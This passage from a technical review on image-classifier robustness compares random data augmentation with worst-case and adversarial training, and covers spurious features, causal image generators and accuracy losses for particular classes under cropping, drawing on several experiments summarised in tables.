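The argument for excluding a small share of perturbations is that guarding against all of them lowers accuracy. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points, and the probabilistic method lowered it by less than one. They argue that a few rare events account for much of the performance lost by worst-case solutions, and note that engineers in control theory and operations research often design systems to satisfy a constraint with high probability instead of always. Zhang and colleagues add that many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level. Sensor noise and camera shake are not chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, so protecting against a perturbation that occurs once in a billion photographs may not justify any loss of accuracy on the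 rest.

This argument fails against an attacker, who has no reason to draw perturbations from $\pi$ and can search for the excluded 1%. That is why a model that handles 99% of random perturbations on nearly nine images in ten has only 0.7% accuracy under attack. The attacker doesn't even need control over the whole perturbation, because Fawzi and colleagues' result about subspaces implies that a small part of it is enough.

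Perturbations from the excluded share can also occur by chance, without an attacker. Suppose a road-sign classifier fails on 1% of the perturbations of a certain sign, and each passing car encounters an independently drawn perturbation. After 100 cars, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. If a failure can cause a crash, the number of failures and the harm from each one matter, but the quantile measures neither. CVaR at least accounts for the size of the worst losses.

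Even without repeated exposure, the guarantee depends on $\pi$, and conditions in use may follow another distribution. If no perturbation is more than $c$ times as common in use as under $\pi$, a model that fails on a share $\rho$ of perturbations in training fails on at most $c\rho$ of them in use. With $\rho=1\%$ and $c=10$, the model may fail on up to 10% of perturbations in use. A camera mounted at a 28-degree angle tilts every photograph by the same amount, so $c$ has no useful bound. If that tilt is among the 1% of perturbations on which the model fails for most images, the model fails on most of the camera's photographs.

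## Random and worst-case augmentation compared in experiments

The most direct way to compare the two objectives is to train copies of one network on the same set of transformations, some on random draws and others on the most harmful draws, and search every copy for failures. Engstrom and colleagues did this for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

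For each dataset, they trained one network in the usual way, one with every image randomly rotated and shifted at every step, and one with worst-of-10 training. They then measured *grid accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under all 775 transformations on their grid.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
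| MNIST | standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | random | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | random | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

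One way to summarise the table is to ask how much of the worst-of-10 gain random augmentation recovers. For CIFAR-10 the share is

$$\frac{58.90-2.80}{69.17-2.80}\approx 0.85.$$

The same calculation gives 98% for MNIST and 7% for ImageNet.

Accuracy under a single random transformation shows only a small part of this difference. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training beats random augmentation by less than two percentage points on that measure, but by more than ten in grid accuracy. On ImageNet the differences are 4.6 and 19.9 points. The gap is smaller under a single random transformation because one draw usually misses an image's failures. The CIFAR-10 network trained with random augmentation gets about 9% of randomly transformed images wrong, while 41% of the images fail somewhere on the grid, so an image that can fail does so on roughly a fifth of its transformations on average.

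### How to read the recovered share

The shares of 98% and 85% overstate how close random augmentation comes to worst-case training, because worst-of-10 training only roughly approximates it. Ten random draws often miss the harmful transformations, as explained in the calculation of missed failures. When Engstrom and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network trained with random augmentation, it got 20% of the images wrong under at least one of ten random transformations, but 41% wrong under at least one transformation in the full grid. A more thorough search during training might raise grid accuracy further, as Engstrom and colleagues conjecture, and random augmentation would then recover a smaller share of the gain.

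The very low starting points also make the shares look good. On MNIST, random augmentation recovers 98% of the gain, but over 50% more images still fail somewhere on the grid than after worst-of-10 training (4.2% compared with 2.7%).

The ImageNet figure of 7% needs the opposite correction, upward. Random augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points there, and any photograph misclassified when unaltered also counts as a failure on the grid. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly when unaltered, 41% stayed correct across the whole grid with standard training, 50% with random augmentation and 69% with worst-of-10. On this measure, random augmentation recovers about 30% of worst-of-10's gain over standard training.

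The ImageNet baseline already includes some augmentation, since standard ImageNet training uses random crops. Without crops, grid accuracy was 16.5%, and random cropping nearly doubled it even without added rotations and shifts.

Worst-of-10 training drew its transformations from the same range as random augmentation and lost no accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that protecting a model against rotations and shifts must reduce its ordinary accuracy. The method did require extra computation during training.

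Some of the extra computation can be moved from training to prediction. Engstrom and colleagues also classified several randomly transformed copies of each test image and took the most common answer, which requires several passes through the network per prediction. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with random augmentation, this voting raised grid accuracy from 58.9% to 69.7%, about the level of worst-of-10 training without voting. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy from 32.9% to 44.5%, still well below the 52.8% from worst-of-10 training without voting.

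Training on a wider range of transformations than the test requires is another improvement that takes little extra compute. Extending the random transformations to 40 degrees and about 13% of the image size raised grid accuracy on the original range from 58.9% to 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 33.9% on ImageNet. Neither change closed the gap to worst-of-10.

### Adding a consistency penalty

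Random augmentation could fall short because it rarely draws the harmful transformations, or because it puts too little pressure on the network when it does draw them. The experiments of Yang and colleagues help to separate these explanations. They used the same range of rotations and shifts, and added a consistency penalty to both random and worst-of-10 training. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for an image $x$, and $x'$ is a transformed copy, one version of the training loss is

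$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

The first term penalizes a wrong answer on the original image, and the second penalizes a different answer on the copy. The random version draws a single $x'$ at random, while the worst-of-10 version draws ten copies and keeps the one whose output differs most from the original's. The worst-of-10 variant in the table below also differs in computing the first term on the transformed copy, but this changed grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 points.

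Yang and colleagues averaged each result over five training runs. Their second dataset, SVHN, consists of house numbers photographed from the street.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Random with penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
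| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Random augmentation with a penalty did slightly better than worst-of-10 augmentation without one, and used a fraction of the computation. On CIFAR-10, the penalty added 15 points to random augmentation, although the network still saw only one random copy of each image per step. Much of random augmentation's shortfall therefore came from training that constrained the network too weakly, rather than from a lack of harmful draws. This fits the earlier result that the variance penalty implicit in augmentation fades as a classifier becomes confident.

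Searching for harmful copies still helps once the penalty is in place, by four points on CIFAR-10 and two on SVHN. The benefits of the search and the penalty overlap, so although the penalty alone gains 15 points over random augmentation on CIFAR-10 and the search alone gains 13, together they gain only 19.

This comparison favours the penalised methods because Yang and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by grid accuracy on the test set, an advantage these methods would not have on new data. The unpenalised methods had a smaller advantage of the same kind, since Yang and colleagues trained them with two batch sizes and reported the better result. The penalised methods beat the unpenalised ones over a wide range of $\lambda$, so the choice of $\lambda$ is unlikely to explain a gain as large as 15 points. The 2.3-point lead of random draws with a penalty over plain worst-of-10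 is less certain.

Yang and colleagues' results also show that the share of the gain recovered by random augmentation depends on which worst-case method it is compared with. Against plain worst-of-10, random augmentation recovers 89% of the gain on SVHN, 79% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. Against worst-of-10 with a penalty, the shares are 86%, 72% and 53%. (For CIFAR-100, the penalty was on squared differences between outputs.) In both comparisons, random augmentation recovers less of the gain on the harder datasets.

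### Better searches do not always train better networks

If worst-of-10 is a coarse search, drawing more transformations should help. Yang and colleagues tried 20 draws instead of 10 in the penalised CIFAR-10 training. Grid accuracy rose from 77.3% to 77.5%, and training took about three times as long. With a different penalty, the gain was 0.9 percentage points.

Gradient search is a weak test of robustness to rotations and shifts. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 89.9% against gradient search but a grid accuracy of only 69.7%. Yet training with five steps of gradient search and a consistency penalty produced the highest grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 of any method in the main comparison, 78.9%. A search that is weak as a test can therefore still be useful in training, where the network changes after every step and the procedure searches again from a new random starting point.

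The grid can also miss failures. Yang and colleagues tested some networks on a finer grid of 7,500 transformations. Worst-case accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.3% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with worst-of-10, and from 75.9% to 74.6% for one trained with worst-of-10 and a penalty. The coarser grid overstates worst-case accuracy for these networks by one or two percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between the training methods.

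Another approach is to build the invariance into the network instead of training for it. Yang and colleagues tested an architecture designed to handle 90-degree turns, mirror images and shifts, though the test used turns of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, its grid accuracy was 16.9% with standard augmentation and 71.6% with random rotations added. An ordinary network trained with random augmentation and a penalty did slightly better, at 73.5%.

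### Pixel attacks

For small changes to individual pixels, random augmentation provides almost none of the gain from adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Robey and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, networks trained with random noise were about 1% accurate or less under attack, as expected from the dimension argument.

Adversarial training against pixel changes does not protect a network against rotations and shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on networks trained this way, grid accuracy on MNIST was 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for standard training. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for standard training and 58.9% for training on random rotations and shifts. If a camera may be tilted, training on random rotations and shifts is therefore far more useful than training on worst-case pixel changes.

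When Engstrom and colleagues combined a pixel attack with a search over rotations and shifts, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the reductions each caused alone.

### Searching for hard augmentations

Around 2020 and 2021, researchers built several methods that keep the variety of random augmentation but choose part of each transformation to raise the model's loss. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, describe MaxUp as starting from Mixup and selecting the blending weights with the highest loss. AugMax applies the same idea to AugMix, a more elaborate random method.

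AugMix passes an image through three chains in parallel, each made of one to three randomly chosen operations. It blends the three results with random weights $w$, and then blends this mixture with the original image in a random proportion $m$. AugMax also chooses the operations at random, but it picks the weights and the proportion by gradient search:

$$(m^*,w^*)=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\;\ell\big(f(g(x;m,w)),y\big),$$

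where $g(x;m,w)$ is the blended image, $m$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in $w$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The network then trains on the original and the blended image in equal parts, with a consistency penalty between them. The search covers only a handful of numbers per image, so it costs much less than a search over all the pixels. On ImageNet, AugMax took about 1.5 times as long to train as AugMix, while Wang and colleagues put the cost of traditional adversarial training at about ten times that of AugMix.

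Wang and colleagues tested AugMax on existing benchmarks, with names ending in "-C", that add noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to standard test sets. AugMax beat the best earlier methods by 3.0% on CIFAR-10-C, 3.5% on CIFAR-100-C and 0.7% on ImageNet-C. But these gains also depended on a new normalisation layer, which processes the more varied features that AugMax produces. Without that layer, Wang and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over AugMix. The gains therefore do not isolate the benefit of replacing random blending weights with worst-case ones.

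AugMix also leaves out training operations that overlap with the corruptions in these tests, so the results measure how well training on one set of changes carries over to another. But the experiments with rotations and shifts used the same set of changes for training and testing.

### Noise and Wasserstein DRO on corrupted photographs

In 2026, Hanselle and colleagues compared random and worst-case training on CIFAR-10-C. They used the same training procedure for all methods and tried the same number of settings for each. The random method added Gaussian noise to the training images. The worst-case method took three gradient steps to find a harmful change to each image within a fixed distance. They call this method Wasserstein DRO, but in this report's terms it is adversarial training.

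The strength of each method has to be chosen, and the choice matters a great deal. Hanselle and colleagues tried three rules. The first selects the setting that does best on clean validation images. The second divides the 19 types of corruption into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) and, for each group, selects the setting that does best on the other three. The third selects on images with the same corruptions as the test, which indicates what perfect tuning could achieve but is rarely possible in practice. The table shows the resulting error rates at a medium level of corruption.

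| Method | Selected on clean images | Selected on other corruptions | Selected on the same corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |

Under the second rule, which is closest to preparing for an unknown shift, adding noise achieves about a third of the improvement from Wasserstein DRO. With selection on clean images, it achieves almost none. Strong noise helps only once conditions change, so there is little reason to choose it based on performance on clean images.

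The strongest noise in the search had a length of about 5.8, in the units of the network's normalised inputs, while the largest radius for Wasserstein DRO was about 0.7. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so it typically moves an image only $5.8/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.10$ along any one of them. A worst-case change can therefore move an image several times as far along a given harmful direction as the noise does, which may explain why the noise helped less.

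Wasserstein DRO took about 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 7 for ERM. Averaged over combinations with other methods, it lowered the error on 15 of the 19 corruption types but raised it by 6.2 points on reduced contrast and 2.6 points on fog. Contrast and fog corruptions change the whole image in a coordinated way and can move it much farther than the radius used in training (see the section on shifts that augmentation leaves out).

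### Combining the average and the worst case

Practitioners can combine the two approaches. Hanselle and colleagues trained networks with all 32 combinations of five methods and tuned each combination on clean validation data. ERM had an average error of 24.8% over the corruptions. Mixup alone lowered it to 23.8%, Wasserstein DRO alone to 20.8%, and the two together to 18.1%. The best combination also included label smoothing, which makes each label slightly less certain, and had an error of 15.7%.

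Every combination that Hanselle and colleagues selected on corrupted images included Wasserstein DRO, and nearly every one included Mixup. A method that only averages, such as Mixup, can thus be useful even where it is a poor substitute for a worst-case search, because it improves the distribution around which that search is done.

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect on accuracy. Its method, DRO-Augment, blends training images and then adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This penalty is the first-order approximation of the Wasserstein worst case described in the previous section, so the method does not search for harmful images. Hu, Jin and colleagues combined the penalty with ordinary Mixup, Manifold Mixup (which blends a network's internal features)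 and NoisyMix (which also injects noise and trains for stable outputs).

On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, adding the worst-case penalty changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points and lowered it slightly in two of the six comparisons. The choice of augmentation mattered far more. Without the penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 75.5% with no blending, 79.3% with Mixup and about 91.5% with NoisyMix.

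The penalty's clear benefit was better *calibration*, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. For NoisyMix on CIFAR-10-C, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 20.8 to 7.8 percentage points. All of these results come from a single random seed, so the small changes in accuracy may be due to chance, but the calibration error fell in all six comparisons and in all six with a second network type.

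The two studies approximate the worst case differently, which may be one reason their effects on accuracy differ. Hanselle and colleagues use a three-step search to find an altered image and then train on it, while the gradient penalty only measures how steep the loss is at the original point. The studies also used different networks and different selections of corruptions, so the comparison does not prove that the search caused the difference.

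### A task where noise did slightly better

Hanselle and colleagues tested the same methods on reward modelling, and the ranking changed. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Hanselle and colleagues trained on pairs from conversations about being helpful and tested on pairs from conversations about avoiding harm. Their reward model was a small network on top of frozen text representations of 1,024 numbers each. Both the noise and the worst-case changes altered these numbers, not the text.

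ERM chose the wrong response in 49.0% of the test pairs, hardly better than chance. With settings selected on the helpfulness data, the error was 38.8% for noise and 40.1% for Wasserstein DRO. With settings selected on half of the harmlessness data and tested on the other half, the errors were 38.6% and 39.6%.

Hanselle and colleagues limited the strength of each method by how much it reduced performance on ordinary validation data, so their result does not show that random changes are better than worst-case changes of the same size. Noise reduced performance so little that its length could reach about six times the typical distance between two training examples, while the radius for Wasserstein DRO was at most about 3% of that distance. Dividing the noise length by $\sqrt{1024}=32$ gives the distance it moves a representation along a typical direction, which for the strongest noise is still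 about six times the largest worst-case change. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation favoured the worst-case method. The comparison is still useful to practitioners, who care how much accuracy they gain for a given loss on ordinary data, but its result depends on how much noise the task tolerates.

### When there are only a few groups

Training on the average also did well when the uncertainty set contained only a few known groups. Hanselle and colleagues compared Group DRO with reweighting on Waterbirds. Reweighting trains on an average in which all four combinations of bird and background count equally.

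| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.6% | 91.0% |
| Equal weights for the four groups | 80.6% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, recomputed from each batch | 79.7% | 93.1% |
| Group DRO, weights updated gradually | 81.4% | 92.8% |

Each figure is a mean over three runs, and worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points between runs, so the three robust methods are practically tied. Recomputing the maximum from each batch can miss the smallest group, because about a fifth of the batches contain no image from it. In those batches, the method uses the worst group present. Gradual updates carry over information from earlier batches, and equal weights avoid the problem because they don't depend on the current losses.

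## Shifts that augmentation leaves out and classes it harms

In the experiments with rotations and shifts, the networks met the same transformations in training and in testing. Models in use often meet changes that nobody put on the list. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. In 95% of its training photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, and in the other 5% it is the other way round. One simple rule is to answer "cow" whenever the ground is green. Rotating a photograph does not change the colour of the ground, so the rule gives the same answer at every angle. More generally, if a predictor $f$ uses only features that the transformations in $T$ leave unchanged, then for every image

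$$\max_{t\in T}\,\ell(f(t(x)),y)=\ell(f(x),y).$$

The rule therefore classifies 95% of the photographs correctly even under the worst rotation of each one, but it misclassifies every cow on a farm that keeps its cows on a beach. Testing more angles would not reveal this failure, because rotating a photograph does not change the kind of ground the cow is standing on.

A network that recognised the animals by their shape would get every photograph right, but networks rely on backgrounds, as the worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds showed. The transformations have to change the background to discourage networks from relying on it.

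### Augmentations that act on the spurious feature

The ground in this example is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but does not influence it. Such features often come from a *confounder*, a hidden cause that affects both the input and the label. Akbar and colleagues describe label-preserving augmentation as a *soft* intervention, which changes the mechanism that produces the inputs instead of fixing the input at a set value. For a linear model with Gaussian variables and unlimited data, they prove that such an augmentation never increases the error from confounding, and that it reduces this error exactly when it perturbs spurious features.

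A small regression problem shows how this works. Suppose a farm wants to predict a cow's milk yield from a photograph. The yield is the cow's size plus the quality of its pasture. The greenness of the background is the quality of the pasture plus some unrelated variation from the weather. If size, pasture and weather are independent and each has variance 1, least squares gives greenness a weight of 1/2. This helps as long as each cow stands on its own pasture, but a greener backdrop would not make a cow produce more milk. Adding random noise of variance $v$ to the greenness during training lowers its weight to

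$$w=\frac{1}{2+v}.$$

With $v=2$ the weight is 1/4. The squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.625 for cows on their own pasture and falls from 1.5 to 1.125 for cows in front of randomly assigned backgrounds, where the best possible error is 1. Adding noise to the greenness and rotating the photographs both keep the label correct, but only the noise makes the model more robust. Rotation changes neither size nor greenness, so the weight stays at 1/2.

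This condition still applies when training searches for the worst transformation. Akbar and colleagues' second method penalises outputs that vary with the transformation's parameters, and multiplies the ordinary loss by $\alpha$. In the linear model, this is equivalent to training against the worst transformations in a set whose variance is up to $1+1/\alpha$ times that of the original augmentation. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight on greenness falls from 1/4 to about 0.04. If the augmentation only rotates, the weight stays at 1/2.

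They also tested both methods on data from an optical device. A laptop screen displays images of 3×3 pixels, a webcam records them, and a light sensor responds to the screen. A hidden setting controls two lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the sensor. Across 12 datasets, adding noise to the recorded images estimated the screen's true effect more accurately than ERM did, and the worst-case method was more accurate still.

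Users rarely know which features are spurious, so Akbar and colleagues advise them to apply label-preserving augmentations generously. In theory this does no harm under interventions, but it can raise the error on data like the training data, as the milk example shows. The advice also depends on the labels staying correct after augmentation, and Akbar and colleagues leave cases where invariance is approximate or violated to future work.

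### Generating images with a causal graph

A generative model can make changes that rotations and crops cannot, such as putting a cow on sand. But changing one variable requires deciding which others should change with it. In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, only variables downstream of the changed one should respond.

*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) shows why synthetic data that look nearly right can still mislead. Suppose $x$ is $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal probability, and $y$ is the sign of $x$. A generator that replaces both values of $x$ with 0 moves each example by only $\varepsilon$, so its data are close to the original in Wasserstein distance. But $x$ then carries no information about $y$, and the lowest possible squared error rises from 0 to 1. Visentin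 and Cheridito therefore use a stricter distance that considers only transport plans that respect the causal graph. They prove that a small error in this distance changes the best achievable loss only slightly, and build a generator that produces each variable from its direct causes.

They tested it on simulated linear models with ten variables. Each generator learned from 10,000 examples and produced 10,000 synthetic ones. They trained a predictor on the synthetic examples, using only the direct causes of its targets, and then randomly changed the mechanisms of other variables. Predictors trained on data from the causal generator had a clearly lower worst-case error than those trained on data from standard generators, which ignore the graph. However, the causal generator was given the true graph, which users would normally have to estimate.

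The benefit was much smaller on medical images. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They selected training images in which the condition was correlated with the patient's sex, then added one synthetic image for each real one, reversing the correlation in the synthetic set. Their three generators differed in how they treated variables such as age and lung volume when another variable changed. The "deterministic" generator handled each variable separately, the "undirected" one adjusted every associated variable, and the "causal" one adjusted only the variables that the changed one affects.

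The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Averaged over 21 combinations of bias and label availability, AUC was 78.9% without synthetic images. With newly sampled images, it was 80.7% for the deterministic generator, 82.2% for the undirected one and 82.3% for the causal one. Modelling which variables were related therefore helped, but also modelling the direction of causation added only 0.1 percentage points.

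The causal direction mattered more for differences between age groups. In the assumed graph, age affects the risk of effusion. The undirected generator also lets effusion affect age, so it tends to make healthy patients younger, which strengthens the link between age and disease. On a second collection of X-rays, the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without augmentation, 0.070 with the undirected generator, 0.055 with the deterministic one and 0.052 with the causal one.

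Two of their results show the limits of the approach. On coloured digits with a known causal graph, reversing the graph's arrows made the causal generator as bad as the worse of the other two. When every man in the training images was healthy and every woman had the condition, AUC was 50.3% without augmentation and at most 51.8% with newly sampled images, hardly better than guessing. Without images of men with the condition, the generator could not learn which features came from the disease and which from the patient's sex.

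### How far gains carry over to other corruptions

Image corruption benchmarks try to test unforeseen shifts by excluding the test corruptions from training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that this exclusion is not enough. An overlay of several slightly shifted copies of a photograph looks much like motion blur, so training on such overlays improves accuracy on blurred images even though blur itself was excluded from training.

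They measured this similarity with a network trained on ordinary images. For each transformation $t$, they averaged the change it causes in the network's last hidden layer, which gives a vector $v(t)$. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption $c$ is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|v(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[v(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations from the scheme. Because of the minimum, a single similar transformation is enough to make $d$ small. This choice reflects an experiment in which they mixed two kinds of training corruption, impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero, which fits the earlier result that a flexible predictor needs only occasional examples of each version.

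Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with combinations closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it. Brightness was an exception.

To find out how much of the improvement was specific to the benchmark, they built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to the existing ones. They adjusted the severity so that a network with default augmentation did about equally well on both sets. The table gives error rates on ImageNet. AutoAugment uses a learned list of operations, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and DeepAugment distorts a network's internal representation of an image.

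| Augmentation | Usual corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions | Hardest dissimilar corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% | 84.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 86.5% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 82.1% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 76.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 74.3% |

Patch Gaussian improves on default augmentation by 8.8 points on the usual corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. AugMix, which combines many operations, keeps about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions. Several robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions are probably not harder in general.

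The last column gives the highest error on any of the ten new corruptions, which can rise even when the average falls. AutoAugment lowers the average error by two points but raises the highest error. The contrast is larger on CIFAR-10, where switching from default augmentation to Patch Gaussian lowers the average error on the new corruptions from 27.1% to 23.8% but raises the highest from 43.3% to 59.5%.

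### Does it help to stay close to the original image?

A different account of coverage concerns the area immediately around each training image. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) starts from the idea that a small change to the input often has the same effect on a network's output as some small change to its parameters. If the loss stays low throughout a small ball around each image, it should then also stay low when the parameters change slightly, which makes the solution a *flat minimum*. Yoo and Yoon argue that an augmentation leads to flatter minima if it gives positive probability to every point in such a ball.

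They use this to bound the error on new data. In simplified form,

$$\text{new error}\;\le\;\text{augmented training error}+\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|+\text{complexity}.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the original training data, $Q$ is the new distribution, and $A$ ranges over sets of possible examples. Wider coverage around each image reduces the complexity term but does not change the middle term. If the training data contain only photographs and the new data only sketches, the middle term equals 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The theory can therefore support claims of robustness to mild shifts, but it gives no guarantee for a shift to entirely different images.

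Yoo and Yoon compared five augmentations. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, PixMix blends in other pictures, and StyleAug changes an image's style. The table shows how many augmented CIFAR-100 images stay within a distance of 0.5 of the original, the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and the accuracy on PACS, a benchmark for transfer between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

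| Method | Copies near the original | Error on CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 42.6% | 82.1% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 46.6% | 83.4% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 35.1% | 79.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 62.3% | 64.4% |
| StyleAug | 0.0% | 70.9% | 83.7% |

On corrupted images, the three methods that cover some of the region near the original beat ERM, and the other two do not. Yoo and Yoon see this as strong support for their theory. They add that DeepAugment does cover the nearby region on ImageNet, where it lowers the corruption error from 69.4% to 56.7%.

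But the amount of coverage does not predict the size of the gain. PixMix has far fewer nearby images than AugMix and a much lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix has about as many nearby images as DeepAugment, but its error is 69.3%, about the same as ERM's. StyleAug has no nearby images and still does best on PACS. The explanation by Mintun and colleagues fits the StyleAug result better, since changing the style of a photograph resembles the shift from photographs to paintings.

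### Classes that lose accuracy

The transformations that augmentation does include can also harm some classes, even when they raise average accuracy. The standard example is random cropping, which trains on a randomly chosen part of each photograph. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) varied the smallest permitted crop on ImageNet from the whole image down to 8% of it, and trained 20 networks at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

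They attribute this to augmentation making some labels wrong. A small crop may still show what one object is but not another, so the same transformation preserves the label for some classes and destroys it for others. They prove, for squared error, that a network that perfectly fits augmented data with wrong labels must differ from the true labelling function. The theorem of Akbar and colleagues does not apply to such classes, because it assumes that the label stays correct.

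The number of harmed classes depends on how one counts. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that random cropping lowered accuracy on 12.3% of ImageNet classes on average, but this count includes small differences that may be noise. Balestriero and colleagues tested each class for significance. At 99% confidence, they found harm in 2.6% of classes for ResNet-50, where chance alone would produce at most about 1%. For two newer architectures, the figures were 0.7% and 0.0%, which chance could explain. Training methods other than augmentation can also harm classes. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, harmed 15.3% of classes in ResNet-50.

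The harm can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues reused their ImageNet networks on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs in 10,000 classes, and trained only a new linear classifier on top. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had used random crops. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) repeated the cropping experiment on three datasets of small images and found the same pattern, and average accuracy declined even faster once the crops became too small.

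### Ambiguous labels and overlapping classes

Much of the reported harm on ImageNet comes from its labels. Each photograph has a single label, although many show several objects and some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with corrected labels, counting any right answer as correct. For the 50 classes that had lost the most accuracy, the average loss shrank from about five percentage points to one. The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy.

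To explain the remaining losses, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which classes the networks confused. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but still carry the label "car". Suppose the augmented data contain 100 close-ups of wheels, 60 from photographs of cars and 40 from photographs of wheels. Answering "car" every time gives the lowest average error, but it mislabels all 40 close-ups from photographs of wheels. Milder cropping of cars might reduce the 60 to 30, and "wheel" would then be the better answer. Milder cropping of wheels would instead reduce the 40, which would favor "car" even more.

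This may explain why Balestriero and colleagues' earlier remedy failed when they stopped random cropping for the harmed classes. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the 50 classes with the largest increase in wrongly assigned images under strong cropping. For each class, they chose the strength that produced the fewest total errors, counting both missed members of the class and images wrongly assigned to it.

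| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The new policy recovers nearly half of the accuracy that the harmed classes lose under strong cropping, but lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points. These figures use the original labels, so part of the recovery may only reflect a change in which of two acceptable labels the network outputs. About 16% of the confusions in the most affected classes were between two acceptable labels. Another 53% involved similar but distinct objects such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% involved objects that often appear together, and 10% involved unrelated objects such as a bath towel and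 a pillow.

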